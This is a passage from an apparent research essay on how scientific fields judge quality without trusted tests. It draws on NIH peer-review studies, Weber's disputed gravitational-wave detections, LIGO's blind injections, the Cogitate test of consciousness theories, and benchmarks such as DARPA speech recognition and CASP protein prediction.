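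Some of those 96 citations may have nothing to do with reviewers' judgement. Fang and colleagues point out that newer grants tended to have better scores, because funding had become more competitive, and also more citations, because researchers now cite more papers. Li and Agha avoided this problem by comparing grants from the same year. But range restriction affects both studies (the average score in Li and Agha's sample was already about 14), so we can't learn much from either about the applications the NIH turned down.

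The NIH sometimes funds applications despite poor scores, and the evidence on whether its staff choose well is mixed. Li and Agha found that the roughly 1% of grants with scores worse than 50 did better than their scores suggested, so programme officers (the staff who manage grants) may have spotted something the reviewers missed. But *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding* found that, for NIH postdoctoral training awards, reviewers' recommendations predicted later research careers better than staff discretion did. Staff may find it easier to choose a few exceptions than to choose well in general.

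Medical journals also seem to do better at screening out weak work than at finding the best. *In This Issue* (2015), a summary in the journal *PNAS*, describes a study by Siler, Lee and Bero of 1,008 manuscripts submitted to *Annals of Internal Medicine*, *The BMJ* and *The Lancet* in 2003 and 2004. Manuscripts with lower scores from reviewers later received fewer citations, and so did those that editors rejected without review. But the journals had rejected all 14 of the most-cited manuscripts, 12 of them without review.

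These journals reject nearly everything. If they had accepted 6% of manuscripts by lottery, they would have missed all of the top 14 about 42% of the time. So the result doesn't show that editors are biased against outstanding work, though it gives no sign that they can recognise it either. Some of the 14 may also have been better suited to specialist journals. According to EASE's *B* (2016), a digest for science editors, the study suggests that methods which raise the average quality of published papers may also increase the risk of rejecting unconventional ones.

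### Why citations are a weak yardstick

These studies use citations to measure a paper's value, but citations capture only part of it. Cortes and Lawrence acknowledge that they leave out a paper's use in industry and public policy. Famous scientists also attract citations partly because they are famous. Publication in a leading journal brings a paper more readers, so a journal's decision to accept it can add to the citations that later seem to justify that decision.

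The problem is much worse in a small field. Suppose fifty people write and review nearly all the papers on a topic, and most of them share a mistaken assumption. They will give high scores to papers that rely on the assumption and later cite those papers. The scores will predict citations very well, but only because the same people produced both. Predictive validity here is little more than inter-rater agreement measured a few years later. AI safety as a whole has more than fifty researchers, but some of its specialties could easily have this problem.

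Citations also arrive at different speeds. In *Bias Against Novelty in Science* (2017), Wang, Veugelers and Stephan looked for papers whose reference lists combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together. The most novel papers were more likely than others to be among the most cited in the long run, but had no such advantage in the first few years. They also tended to appear in less prestigious journals. A funder that judged its reviewers by citations after three years would therefore undervalue those who had backed the most original work.

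Authors may know things about their papers' prospects that reviewers can't see in the finished paper, such as how fragile a result was or which promising follow-ups are already under way. In an experiment at ICML in 2023, which Buxin Su and colleagues describe in *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025), 1,342 researchers ranked their own submissions. The papers they ranked highest later received about twice as many citations as those they ranked lowest, and the rankings predicted citations better than review scores did. Authors may also promote their favourites more, which would increase citations whether or not the papers were better.

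The rankings didn't affect which papers ICML accepted, so authors had little reason to be dishonest, though they might have more if their answers counted. Each ranking also compares only one person's papers, while most funders have to choose between different people. Still, a funder could ask applicants with several ideas which they think is most promising.

### Do reviewers penalise novelty?

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports one of the best experiments on how reviewers treat novel proposals and proposals close to their own work. The researchers worked with a US medical school on a real competition for research ideas about endocrine disease. It drew 150 proposals of about six pages each, and 12 winners received $2,500. The researchers randomly assigned 15 proposals to each of 142 evaluators from the school's faculty,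 some of whom had never published on the disease. The evaluators did not know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them.

Boudreau and colleagues found that evaluators were harsher on proposals close to their own work. They measured closeness by comparing the standard medical keywords for each proposal with those for the evaluator's publications. Moving from the closest pairing to the most distant raised the score by about 1.1 points on a ten-point scale. This is a large effect, because scores had a standard deviation of only 1.7 points after adjusting for differences between proposals and between evaluators. In a simulation that used only the closest experts' scores, proposals moved by more than 30 places on average in the ranking of 150.

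Boudreau and colleagues think that experts are harsher because they notice more problems. An outsider can see why a cure would be valuable, but it may take a specialist to see that the proposed experiment won't work. Experts also seem to have been harsher in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, the grant study in which experts agreed no more than other reviewers. Krisch reports in *Tough Crowd* that the study's harshest critiques often came from the reviewers who knew the field best.

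Highly novel proposals also got lower scores, and the penalty was about as large as the one for closeness. Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty by the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of about 21 million articles. A little novelty raised scores, and the penalty applied only to the most novel proposals.

The evidence on novelty is weaker than the evidence on closeness, because nobody can randomly assign novelty to a proposal. Boudreau and colleagues could not rule out that very novel proposals were worse bets on average. They also had no measure of which ideas later succeeded, so they could show that close experts gave lower scores but not that those scores were too low. Wang and colleagues' results give some reason to think a penalty for novelty is a mistake, at least for a funder who can wait for the benefits and tolerate many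 failures. But they studied only published papers, and the worst novel ideas may never have been published.

### What close reviewers know and whom they favour

NIH reviewers seem to favour work related to their own. *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013) studied 93,558 grant applications and counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Better scientists get more citations from everyone, including reviewers, so a simple comparison of related and unrelated applicants would be misleading.

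NIH committees have permanent members, who serve four-year terms, and temporary members, who come in as needed. Permanent members have more influence, partly because they write more of the initial assessments, but the two groups have similar records and many people serve in both roles at different times. Li's solution was to compare applicants with the same total number of related reviewers but different numbers of permanent ones. These applicants should differ mainly in how much influence their related reviewers had.

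Li also needed a measure of quality that worked for rejected applications. The NIH expects so much preliminary work that applicants often publish the research whether or not they get the grant. Li matched the titles of applications to papers that the same applicants published within a year of the review, too soon for the grant to have paid for them. Li then counted the citations to those papers.

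In simplified form, Li estimated the equation

chance of funding = a + bR + (c + dR)Q

where Q is the quality of the application and R is 1 if the applicant has a related permanent reviewer and 0 otherwise. If b is positive, related applicants have an advantage at every level of quality, which Li interprets as bias. If d is positive, quality makes more difference to the chances of related applicants, which means the committee is better at telling good applications from bad ones in areas its influential members know.

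Each additional related permanent reviewer increased an applicant's chance of funding by about 0.7 percentage points, from an average of 21.4%, and Li attributes about 0.5 points of this to bias. But funding decisions were over 50% more responsive to quality when a permanent member worked in the applicant's area. A related reviewer therefore doesn't always help an applicant, because someone who knows the area can also recognise a weak proposal.

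To find out whether reviewers' knowledge was worth their bias, Li estimated which applications would have won if committees had treated applicants related to permanent members as unrelated. Fewer related applicants would have received grants, but the funded research would have produced 2 to 3% fewer citations and publications, because the loss of the reviewers' information would have slightly outweighed the gain from removing their bias. The published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017), is a little more cautious and concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias.

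The NIH already barred applicants' co-authors, advisers and colleagues from discussing or voting on their applications, so Li's study is about reviewers with the same research interests as an applicant, not the applicant's friends. Its findings are therefore not an argument against conflict-of-interest rules. Measuring quality by citations is a further problem, because if researchers in a subfield overrate one another's work, they will also cite it too much, and Li's method will count some of their bias as good judgement.

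The calculation also leaves out how bias might discourage people. In *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), an American Economic Association interview, Li worried that students from minority groups or rural institutions might avoid a field that looks too "clubby". Li also told Love, in *When the Experts Are Biased*, that researchers who expect committees to be biased against them may put less work into their research and applications. These harms could easily outweigh a 3% gain in citations, but nobody has measured them.

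Boudreau and colleagues found that close reviewers were harsher, but Li found that they were more generous. This may be because the studies defined closeness differently. Li counted reviewers as close if they had cited the applicant, so they had probably found the work useful. Boudreau and colleagues looked for shared keywords, which might identify rivals. The results may also differ because the medical school in Boudreau's study hid applicants' names and had evaluators score alone, while the NIH reviewers in Li's study knew who had applied and could argue for them in a meeting. The NIH committees also varied a lot. In the bottom quarter to a third, better applications were less likely to win funding, so closeness to applicants is only a small part of why some committees choose badly.

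### When nearly all the reviewers know each other

Li's estimate depends on the committee having plenty of other reviewers. The average NIH committee had 30 reviewers, only two of whom had cited a given applicant, so ignoring those two would have left 28 competent scientists. A small specialty within AI safety may have only a handful of people who can judge a proposal properly, and most of them may have worked with the applicant or received money from the same funder. A strict rule against such ties could then exclude everyone who understands the work.

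This suggests that excluding close reviewers would lose more information in AI safety than at the NIH. But the bias could also be worse, because the remaining ties would include friendships and shared employers, which the NIH doesn't allow. None of these studies measured either effect in AI safety, so Li's figure of 2 to 3% is a poor guide to whether such a rule would help or hurt. Hiding applicants' names would probably do less than it did at the medical school, because in a small field reviewers can often guess who wrote a proposal.

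A funder might keep some of the knowledge and reduce the bias by separating advice from decisions. Close reviewers could explain what a project depends on and where it is likely to fail, and people from neighbouring specialties could then decide whether to fund it. They would still have to judge how far to trust the advice, which would be easier if the close reviewers made specific claims that others could check.

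## How have young sciences judged claims before they had an accepted test?

A specific claim is useful to an outsider only if people agree on how to check it, and in a young field they often don't. Physicists searching for gravitational waves had this problem for decades because nobody knew what a working detector should record. Neuroscientists who study consciousness have it now because rival theorists disagree about which evidence counts.

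### Weber's signals

Gravitational waves are ripples in space that alternately stretch and squeeze whatever they pass through. Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts them, but as late as 1957 physicists disagreed about whether they carry energy. At a conference that year, Richard Feynman persuaded most of the audience that they do with a thought experiment about two beads on a sticky rod. A passing wave would slide the beads back and forth, friction would warm the rod, and the energy for that heat would have to come from the wave. *A Brief History of Gravitational Waves* (2016) describes how Joseph Weber, an engineer at the University of Maryland, heard this discussion and soon began designing a detector.

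Weber hung an aluminium cylinder about 1.5 metres long from a wire in a vacuum chamber. A gravitational wave of the right frequency would make the cylinder ring faintly, and crystals attached to it would turn the ringing into an electrical signal. But heat also makes the metal vibrate constantly, by about 10⁻¹⁶ metres, less than the width of a proton. Weber therefore built another detector about 1,000 kilometres away, near Chicago, and looked for moments when both signals jumped at the same time, since a local disturbance such as a thunderstorm in Maryland would affect only one detector.

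Two noisy detectors will sometimes jump together by chance. Researchers can estimate how often by shifting one recording in time relative to the other and counting the coincidences again. A gravitational wave crosses the Earth in a fraction of a second, so coincidences between recordings shifted by minutes must be accidental. Physics Today's *Weber Reports 1660‐Hz Gravitational Waves from Outer Space* (1969) reported 17 significant coincidences in the first three months of that year. In 1973 Weber's group reported 139 more coincidences over 21 days than chance would produce, an excess of more than five standard deviations. An article in Physics Today that year noted a serious error in Weber's original statistics, though a correct analysis still left an excess.

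Theorists doubted the signals because they implied so much energy. Many seemed to come from the centre of our galaxy, which would have had to turn about 1,000 times the Sun's mass into gravitational waves every year. Sciama, Field and Rees calculated that losing more than 200 solar masses a year would have weakened the galaxy's gravity so much that astronomers would see it expanding faster than it does. Peter Kafka took into account how inefficiently Weber's bars absorb waves and got three million solar masses a year. The argument was strong but not decisive. Charles Misner, for example, suggested that the source might send its waves in a narrow beam, which would take much less energy.

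About ten groups tried and failed to repeat Weber's result, according to *The Past, Present and Future of the Resonant-Mass Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2010). Tyson at Bell Labs and Levine and Garwin at IBM were the first to report finding nothing. Nautilus dates the consensus against Weber to 1975, although Weber never accepted it.

### The experimenter's regress

The sociologist Harry Collins interviewed the physicists while the dispute was going on, and came to doubt that experiments alone could have ended it. He called the problem the experimenter's regress:

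1. To find out whether detectable gravitational waves reach the Earth, physicists need a good detector.
2. A good detector is one that records the waves if they are there and records nothing if they aren't.
3. To know whether a particular detector does this, physicists need to know whether the waves are there.
4. But that is what they built the detector to find out.

A physicist who detects nothing may have shown that there are no gravitational waves, or may have built a bad detector. Collins contrasted this with a type of laser that was also very hard to copy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* recount that even an experienced physicist with excellent contacts struggled to build one. But everyone could tell when a laser worked, because it could vaporise concrete, while Weber and his critics had no such test for their detectors.

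Without an accepted test, the physicists relied on other evidence of quality. Feiten's *Detecting Gravitational Radiation* lists the reasons they gave Collins for trusting or distrusting an experiment, which included the experimenter's personality, the prestige of the university and even nationality. Weber criticised all six of the main attempts to repeat his work. More surprisingly, other critics of Weber found fault with five of them.

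In "Son of Seven Sexes" (1981), Collins argued that the dispute ended because of how people chose to interpret ambiguous results. Most groups that found no signal were cautious in print because their own experiments might have been at fault. Richard Garwin was the first to state flatly that Weber was wrong, and others followed. A member of Garwin's group told Collins that an ordinary paper reporting no signal "would have just sunk without trace."

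Feiten points out a gap in this argument, which is that physicists who used non-scientific reasons may also have had scientific ones. A busy physicist might judge a colleague by reputation because it is quicker than checking the data.

### Franklin's reply

Allan Franklin, a physicist who also writes on the history and philosophy of experiments, thinks the evidence against Weber was good enough without rhetoric. He sets out his case in *Experiment in Physics* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998), written with Slobodan Perovic. The critics put pulses of known energy into their detectors and recorded them, while Weber's method of analysis missed such pulses. Weber replied that real waves might last longer than the pulses, and his method was better at finding long signals. The critics then tried his method on their own data and still found nothing. They also exchanged recordings and computer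 programs so each group could check the others' work.

Weber's analysis also had serious faults. He admitted to a programming error that had created false coincidences between his detectors. He also reported coincidences between two detectors whose recordings turned out to have been made four hours apart.

Weber may have adjusted his analysis until it produced a signal. In *Two Kinds of Case Study and a New Agreement* (2016), a chapter they wrote together, Franklin and Collins quote a physicist's story that Weber would try a dozen ways of processing the data and twenty thresholds for what counted as a signal. The physicist had not seen this happen, but a rough calculation shows why it would matter. Pure noise produces an apparent effect of three standard deviations about 0.27% of the time. If someone tries 12 × 20 = 240 independent analyses, the chance of at least one such result is

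1 − (1 − 0.0027)²⁴⁰ ≈ 0.48

Analyses of the same data overlap, so the real chance would be lower, but still far above 0.27%. But this much tuning would almost never produce an excess of five standard deviations. A bug that creates false coincidences more plausibly explains results that strong.

Collins answered that calibration need not have settled the dispute, because Weber could have denied that the electrical pulses were a fair substitute for gravitational waves. A pulse pushes on one end of the bar, whereas a wave would act on all of it. Another researcher tried to solve this problem by spinning a metal bar near the detector. But a spinning bar pulls on the detector mainly through ordinary gravity, so Weber could have rejected that test too. Collins thinks Weber weakened his own position by agreeing to calibrate. He also says he never called Weber's critics irrational or claimed that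 replication is impossible.

Collins seems right that Weber could have gone on arguing about calibration. But people could recognise the faults in his analysis without knowing whether gravitational waves exist. A method that finds simultaneous signals in recordings made four hours apart is unreliable either way. The regress makes it hard to prove that a detector which records nothing is working, but people can still challenge a positive claim with evidence that the analysis was wrong.

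Franklin concedes that no formal rule told physicists how many errors were too many, and he calls the episode unusual for physics, where researchers usually have a clearly adequate signal to calibrate with. He and Collins agree in their joint chapter that social factors play some part in whether results are accepted, and they now disagree mostly about how to study history. *Conflicting Expert Testimony and the Search for Gravitational Waves* (2022) also takes a middle position, arguing that the physicists had good reasons to trust some experimenters more than others, so judgements about people could count as evidence. This is reasonable when someone's record shows how carefully they work, but a physicist's nationality would be hard to defend as evidence.

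Later work makes Weber's claim look even less likely. Strong gravitational waves from space typically change an object's length by about one part in 10²¹. For Weber's cylinder, that is about 1.5 × 10⁻²¹ metres, some 65,000 times smaller than the cylinder's constant vibration. Filtering can recover signals weaker than the noise, but Weber's equipment was far from able to recover one this weak.

### LIGO's fake signals

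The detectors that eventually succeeded use lasers to compare the lengths of two perpendicular arms, each several kilometres long. The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) has one in Washington state and one in Louisiana. Its scientists analyse data together with the team behind Virgo, a similar detector in Italy. After Weber, they had reason to expect other physicists to be suspicious of any discovery. They also had to worry that their own hopes would sway their judgment, since a detection would probably win a Nobel Prize.

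The collaborations responded by testing themselves with "blind injections", as LIGO explains. A few trusted members could secretly add fake signals to the data, and they sealed a record of what they had done in an envelope. Everyone else knew there might be one fake, several or none, and agreed to treat any signal as real until they had finished their analysis and someone opened the envelope.

On 16 September 2010, the detectors picked up a strong fake signal that seemed to come from the constellation Canis Major. The scientists, who did not know it was fake, called it the "Big Dog" and alerted astronomers, who pointed telescopes at that part of the sky. Over the next months, teams looked for faults in the instruments and estimated that noise would produce such a coincidence only about once in 7,000 years. A separate committee reviewed the work. The scientists wrote a paper announcing the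 discovery and voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough to publish. They learned that the signal was fake in March 2011, when they opened the envelope with 300 people in the room and another 100 watching by video.

The injection tested people as well as software. Slides from LIGO (2017) describe researchers as tempted either to stay up all night over a possible Nobel Prize or to assume that the signal was fake and get some sleep. Researchers who believed the signal had reason to doubt it because it might be fake, and those who doubted it still had reason to work on it because of the agreement. In an ordinary replication, researchers usually know which answer they hope for and can stop looking for errors when they get it.

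The exercise also exposed an outdated model and a sign error in the software that injected the signal. The analysts had concluded that two black holes had merged, but the signal's makers had meant to imitate a black hole merging with a neutron star (the dense remnant of a collapsed star) somewhere else in the sky. Once the analysts allowed for the software's faults, they recovered the right answer.

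This is good evidence that the collaborations could find a signal of the kind they expected, but weaker evidence that they could find a real one. Collins's objection to calibration applies here too, because a real wave might look different from their models. A successful injection also doesn't show how often noise would fool the analysts, so they needed separate estimates of that, such as the figure of once in 7,000 years. One success is also a small sample, although GWOSC's *S6 Compact Binary Coalescence Hardware Injections* lists six blind injections and tests of the injection system for that run.

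When both LIGO detectors recorded a strong signal on 14 September 2015, the scientists first asked whether it was another fake signal, or injection. In a presentation the next month, Evans (2015) explained that it wasn't an ordinary injection because nobody had made one, and the team had not yet done the calculations needed to inject a signal into the Louisiana detector. The scientists also investigated whether someone had made a "rogue" injection by replacing data files, tampering with the control computers or attaching hidden hardware. They published the discovery in February 2016.

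LIGO had tested its physicists with blind injections, which are fake signals secretly added to the data. This slowed acceptance of its 2015 detection of gravitational waves, because physicists first had to rule out a fake. But because of the tests, hundreds of people had already rehearsed a discovery and agreed on what evidence would be enough. A more independent check came in 2017, when telescopes saw the light from a merger of two neutron stars that LIGO and Virgo had detected.

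### Rival theorists design a test together

Consciousness researchers can't plant a signal in the same way, because they have no agreed model of what the signal looks like. Many have instead tested their own theories with methods they chose themselves. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) notes that whether a study supports a theory often depends on its methods, which suggests that researchers are finding what they expect.

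An adversarial collaboration is meant to prevent this. Supporters of rival theories agree in advance on an experiment for which their theories predict different results, and on what each result would mean. Neutral researchers then collect and analyse the data. In an early example from 1988, the psychologists Erez and Latham, who disagreed about how people respond to goals, designed experiments together, with Edwin Locke as the neutral party.

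Ferrante and colleagues report on a much larger collaboration, Cogitate, that compared two prominent theories of consciousness. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that people become conscious of something when their brain broadcasts information about it widely. In this theory, the broadcast begins with a sudden burst of activity, called ignition, in which the prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain plays a central part. Integrated information theory holds that consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself as a whole, measured by a quantity called phi. Its supporters think the network responsible is mainly towards the back of the brain.

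Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the protocol in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds each, and watched for particular targets. The images were easy to see, so the researchers could assume participants were conscious of them. The researchers tracked blood flow in the brains of 120 participants and measured the brain's magnetic fields in another 102. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls for medical reasons.

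At least two laboratories collected each type of data, and the theorists had no part in collecting or analysing it. For the two non-invasive methods, the researchers used a third of the data to refine their analysis, then ran the final version on the other two thirds. This prevents the kind of tuning people suspected in Weber's case, where the same data shaped the analysis and supplied the result.

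| Question | Integrated information theory | Global neuronal workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where is there information about what a person sees? | Predicted: mostly at the back of the brain. Found, but both sides had agreed that this was not a critical test of the theory. | Predicted: also in the prefrontal cortex. Found for the type of image, but mostly not for which way it faced. |
| What happens while an image stays on the screen? | Predicted: activity at the back lasts as long as the image. Found, though not for which way a face was turned. | Predicted: bursts in the prefrontal cortex when the image appears and disappears. Found only when it appears. |
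| Which regions synchronise? | Predicted: regions at the back, for as long as the image lasts. Not found. | Predicted: visual regions and the prefrontal cortex, briefly. Not found with the agreed measure, but found with another. |

### How badly did the theories fail?

The clearest failure was workspace theory's prediction that the prefrontal cortex would update with another burst when an image disappeared and the participant saw a blank screen. None of the 655 electrodes there showed the predicted pattern of bursts both when the image appeared and when it disappeared.

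A null result like this raises Weber's problem, that the equipment might have been unable to detect the burst. That is unlikely here, because Ferrante and colleagues found the predicted pattern at ten electrodes in visual regions, and many prefrontal electrodes responded when the same images appeared.

Workspace theory also had trouble with the content of what people saw. A program trained on electrode recordings from the prefrontal cortex alone could tell faces from objects with about 70% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. But it couldn't tell which way a face was turned, although participants could plainly see this. The recordings were 5 to 9 times more probable if the prefrontal cortex held no information about the face's direction than if it did, which is moderate evidence that it held none. With the magnetic recordings, accuracy on direction reached 35%, where guessing would give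 33%, but the signal may have leaked in from regions further back in the brain.

Integrated information theory's prediction about synchrony failed. Regions at the back of the brain synchronised only briefly, and mostly at lower frequencies than the theory's supporters had predicted. This null result is less convincing because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas that the prediction concerned, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex.

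Integrated information theory had more passes, but they are weak evidence that it did better. Several other theories also predict that the back of the brain holds most of the information about what people see, so finding it there doesn't favour this theory over those. The prediction about synchrony was more distinctive, and it failed. The test of duration was also fairly lenient, since it required only one feature of the image to behave as predicted. Of the 53 electrodes that responded selectively to faces, only 8 stayed active for as long as the image was on screen.

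Each side explained its failures. Boly, Koch and Tononi, who support integrated information theory, took the results as evidence that the back of the brain is enough for consciousness, and blamed the missing synchrony on where the electrodes happened to be. Stanislas Dehaene, a leading workspace theorist, stressed that the prefrontal cortex had briefly carried information even about images that didn't matter to the task. He suggested that participants may not have consciously noticed when those images disappeared.

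Both explanations are possible, and the numbers partly support the complaint about electrodes. But the theorists accepted the design before they saw the results, and they could have raised these problems then. Readers can therefore tell which parts of each explanation were added after the results, which is usually difficult when theorists run their own tests.

Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner. They acknowledge that they tested each theory's predictions about where and when brain activity occurs, not the mathematical or computational ideas at its core. A theorist could move the "workspace" to a different part of the brain and keep the rest of the theory. They also had no agreed formula for combining the results, so readers who weigh synchrony and duration differently may reach different verdicts from the same data.

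### The pseudoscience dispute

The Cogitate team first announced results in June 2023, and some news coverage described integrated information theory as a leading theory that had done well. That September, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling the theory pseudoscience. They included Bernard Baars, who originated the idea of a global workspace, and the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Patricia Churchland.

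The signatories argued that the experiments had tested only side predictions, which didn't follow from the theory's core. They also objected to the theory's implications, such as that a grid of simple electronic switches could be conscious even while inactive. Nobody knows how to check this. They worried that people might use such a theory in decisions about coma patients or abortion. The letter's opponents answered that a theory can be wrong, or very strange, without being pseudoscience. The philosopher David Chalmers, who thinks the theory has many problems, compared calling it pseudoscience to using a nuclear bomb in a regional dispute.

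Many of the critics published a longer version of their case in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025. "What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?" argued that no experiment could test the core claims of integrated information theory. Tononi and colleagues replied in the same journal that year, in "Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?", that the critics were assuming a rival view, on which consciousness depends only on what a system computes. Integrated information theory starts instead from the features of experience. Its supporters think researchers should test it on people, who can report what they experience, and then apply it to cases where nobody can report anything.

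The critics are largely right about the experiments. Ferrante and colleagues say much the same about what they tested, but they say it about both theories. If an untestable core makes a theory pseudoscience, workspace theory would have a similar problem whenever someone used it to decide whether a machine is conscious. The critics have a better case when they say that integrated information theory makes stranger claims about things that can't report whether they're conscious, so its supporters need more evidence before anyone relies on it in those cases.

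The letter had much less effect as a judgment of quality than Garwin's attack on Weber did. Garwin had his own detector and could point to specific errors. The signatories relied mainly on their number and reputations, and many of them favoured competing theories. Outsiders could learn from their agreement that the theory was controversial, but readers who couldn't follow the arguments had no good way to tell whether it was also wrong.

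No winner has emerged since. The researchers have released their recordings, including those described in *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception*, so that others can try different analyses. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) contains no results, but it sets out plans to test the theories again in monkeys and mice. This should help because the human study could not record single brain cells.

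Some researchers now doubt that choosing between these theories is the right goal. Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen argue in *Neuron* that the grand theories have not proved useful (reported in Highfield, 2026, *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?*). The Transmitter's *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (2026) blames the field's "current impasse" on the assumption that waking life is a stream of conscious representations, while *Beyond Cortical Signatures* puts more of the blame on measurement. The field doesn't yet agree even on why its largest test was inconclusive.

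### What replaced a benchmark, and what it left open

Gravitational-wave physicists relied on known pulses and shared data, and later on planted signals. These checks showed whether a team could find what someone had put there, much as a blind prediction contest tests people against answers the organisers already have. The checks worked well because physicists on all sides accepted general relativity, so they knew roughly what to plant. But the checks never persuaded Weber, and they could not show that nature would produce the same signal.

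Without a benchmark, consciousness researchers tested two theories using predictions that both sides had accepted and laboratories that favoured neither. The tests exposed some specific failures but couldn't show whether the core of either theory is true. To show that, researchers would need systems they knew to be conscious or unconscious without relying on a theory. People who can describe what they see nearly meet this requirement, but machines and inactive grids of switches don't.

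Parts of AI safety research are more like LIGO, in that researchers can deliberately train a fault into a model and ask another team to find it. Faults that arise by accident may be harder to spot, however. Disputes about how future, more capable systems will behave are closer to the dispute over consciousness. Rival researchers could agree on what each view predicts for current models, but if a prediction failed, its supporters might revise only what they expect of current models and keep their view of future ones.

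## How does a field get a test that its members trust?

Some fields have moved from arguing about quality to measuring it. Speech recognition, which turns recorded speech into text, got an accepted test in the 1980s, after funders had lost faith in the field. Protein structure prediction got one in 1994, when researchers began testing their methods on structures that nobody had published yet. Both tests relied on correct answers that already existed or soon would. Much of AI safety research doesn't have such answers.

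### Pierce's attack on speech recognition

In 1969 John Pierce of Bell Labs, AT&T's research laboratory, published a letter called "Whither Speech Recognition?" In a passage that IEEE (2021) reproduces, he complained that the field had glamour and money but less glamorous results, and suggested that researchers ask themselves what they could expect to accomplish. Pierce was hard to ignore because he had supervised the development of the first communications satellite and sat on the US president's science advisory committee.

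Pierce's technical argument, as summarised by Furui (2015) in an essay also called *Whither Speech Recognition?*, was that people hear much less of a conversation than they think and fill in the rest from memory. On a noisy train, a native English speaker can follow a conversation that a fluent non-native speaker can't. Pierce concluded that a machine would need roughly a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language to recognise speech in general. He also thought that researchers had learned nothing solid, because they were collecting experiences instead of doing experiments.

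Bell Labs stopped its speech recognition research for several years, until Itakura, a researcher sent by the Japanese telephone company NTT, restarted it. Pierce had reviewed machine translation in the 1960s and thought the field was prone to "glamor and deceit", and American research on it fell almost to nothing for decades.

Researchers had no good way to prove Pierce wrong. A laboratory could report that its system recognised 95% of words, but this meant little if the laboratory had also picked the speakers and the vocabulary.

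### The common task

In the 1980s the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, returned to speech recognition using what the linguist Mark Liberman calls the common task method. All the teams work on the same task with the same training data, such as recordings with correct transcripts. A neutral body then scores their systems by a fixed formula on test data the teams have never seen. DARPA gave this job to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government agency with no system of its own to promote.

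The usual formula in speech recognition is the word error rate. If a recording contains 200 words, and a system gets 12 of them wrong, misses 5 and adds 3 that nobody said, its error rate is

(12 + 5 + 3) / 200 = 10%

A DARPA manager could use this number without understanding how the systems worked. The manager could stop funding a team that had an impressive theory of language but a high error rate, and fund a team whose crude statistical method kept improving. The manager only had to believe that the test recordings resembled the speech DARPA cared about and that nobody had seen them in advance, which are both much easier to check than a theory of language. The method never refuted Pierce's argument about intelligence, but funders no longer had to settle it before funding research.

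Liberman found that under this method error rates usually fall by a fixed percentage each year until they approach a limit, mostly through many small improvements. Even a gain of one percentage point can be worth celebrating, but detecting gains that small requires a large shared test. If two systems have error rates of 10% and 9% and their errors are independent, the difference between their measured rates has a standard error of about 1.3 points on a test of 1,000 words, which is larger than the improvement itself. On a test of 20,000 words, the standard error is about 0.3 points.

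DARPA later used the same method for machine translation, fingerprint recognition and many other problems. Machine learning has had most of its successes on problems with a common task. People often take this as evidence that the method causes progress, and it probably does. But common tasks are simplest to set up where right answers are easy to collect, and machine learning may do better on those problems even without a common task.

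The method also has drawbacks. A team that wants to understand why something works gets no credit until its error rate falls. And a better score may not be useful. Netflix paid $1 million for the algorithm that best predicted its customers' choices, then never used it.

### CASP's hidden structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can find the shape by experiment, but this may take months or years, so they want to predict it from the amino acid sequence. Anyone can look up a shape that is already in a public database, so every two years since 1994, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) has tested predictions on shapes that are not yet public.

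Laboratories tell the organisers which structures they are about to solve or publish. The organisers release only the sequences, and teams usually have three weeks to submit their predictions. The main score, GDT_TS, compares the position of one carbon atom in each amino acid with its position in the experimental structure. *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* gives the usual definition:

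GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

Here P₁ is the percentage of these atoms within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of the right place, P₂ the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. If the four figures are 40, 60, 80 and 100, the score is 70. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021) gives a rule of thumb that a score of 70 means the overall shape is right, and a score above 95 means the prediction is as accurate as an experiment.

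With the obvious alternative, the square root of the atoms' average squared error, a single loose end can give a good prediction a bad score. If 95 atoms out of 100 are off by 0.5 ångströms and the other five by 20, the error is 4.5 ångströms, which sounds poor. GDT_TS gives 95, which better reflects how much of the protein the prediction got right.

CASP also relies on human judgement. Independent assessors compare the predictions with the experiments, and CASP (2026) bars them from competing in the parts they assess. Competitors may not contact them directly. Assessors can add new measures, but where possible they also apply the previous round's criteria, so everyone can see whether a change in the rankings came from the methods or from the scoring. In the seventh round, twelve years after CASP began, assessors still did not rely on the GDT_TS score alone for the hardest targets. *Critical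 assessment of methods of protein structure prediction*, the overview of that round, reports that they used the score to make a shortlist and then ranked the models by eye.

### AlphaFold 2

Progress was slow in the late 2000s and early 2010s, even though the test was good. Progress sped up after 2016, and then DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, entered a system called AlphaFold.

| Round | Best median score, hardest targets | Best median score, all targets |
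|---|---|---|
| 2016 | about 40 | |
| 2018 (AlphaFold) | 58.9 | 68.5 |
| 2020 (AlphaFold 2) | 87 | 92.4 |

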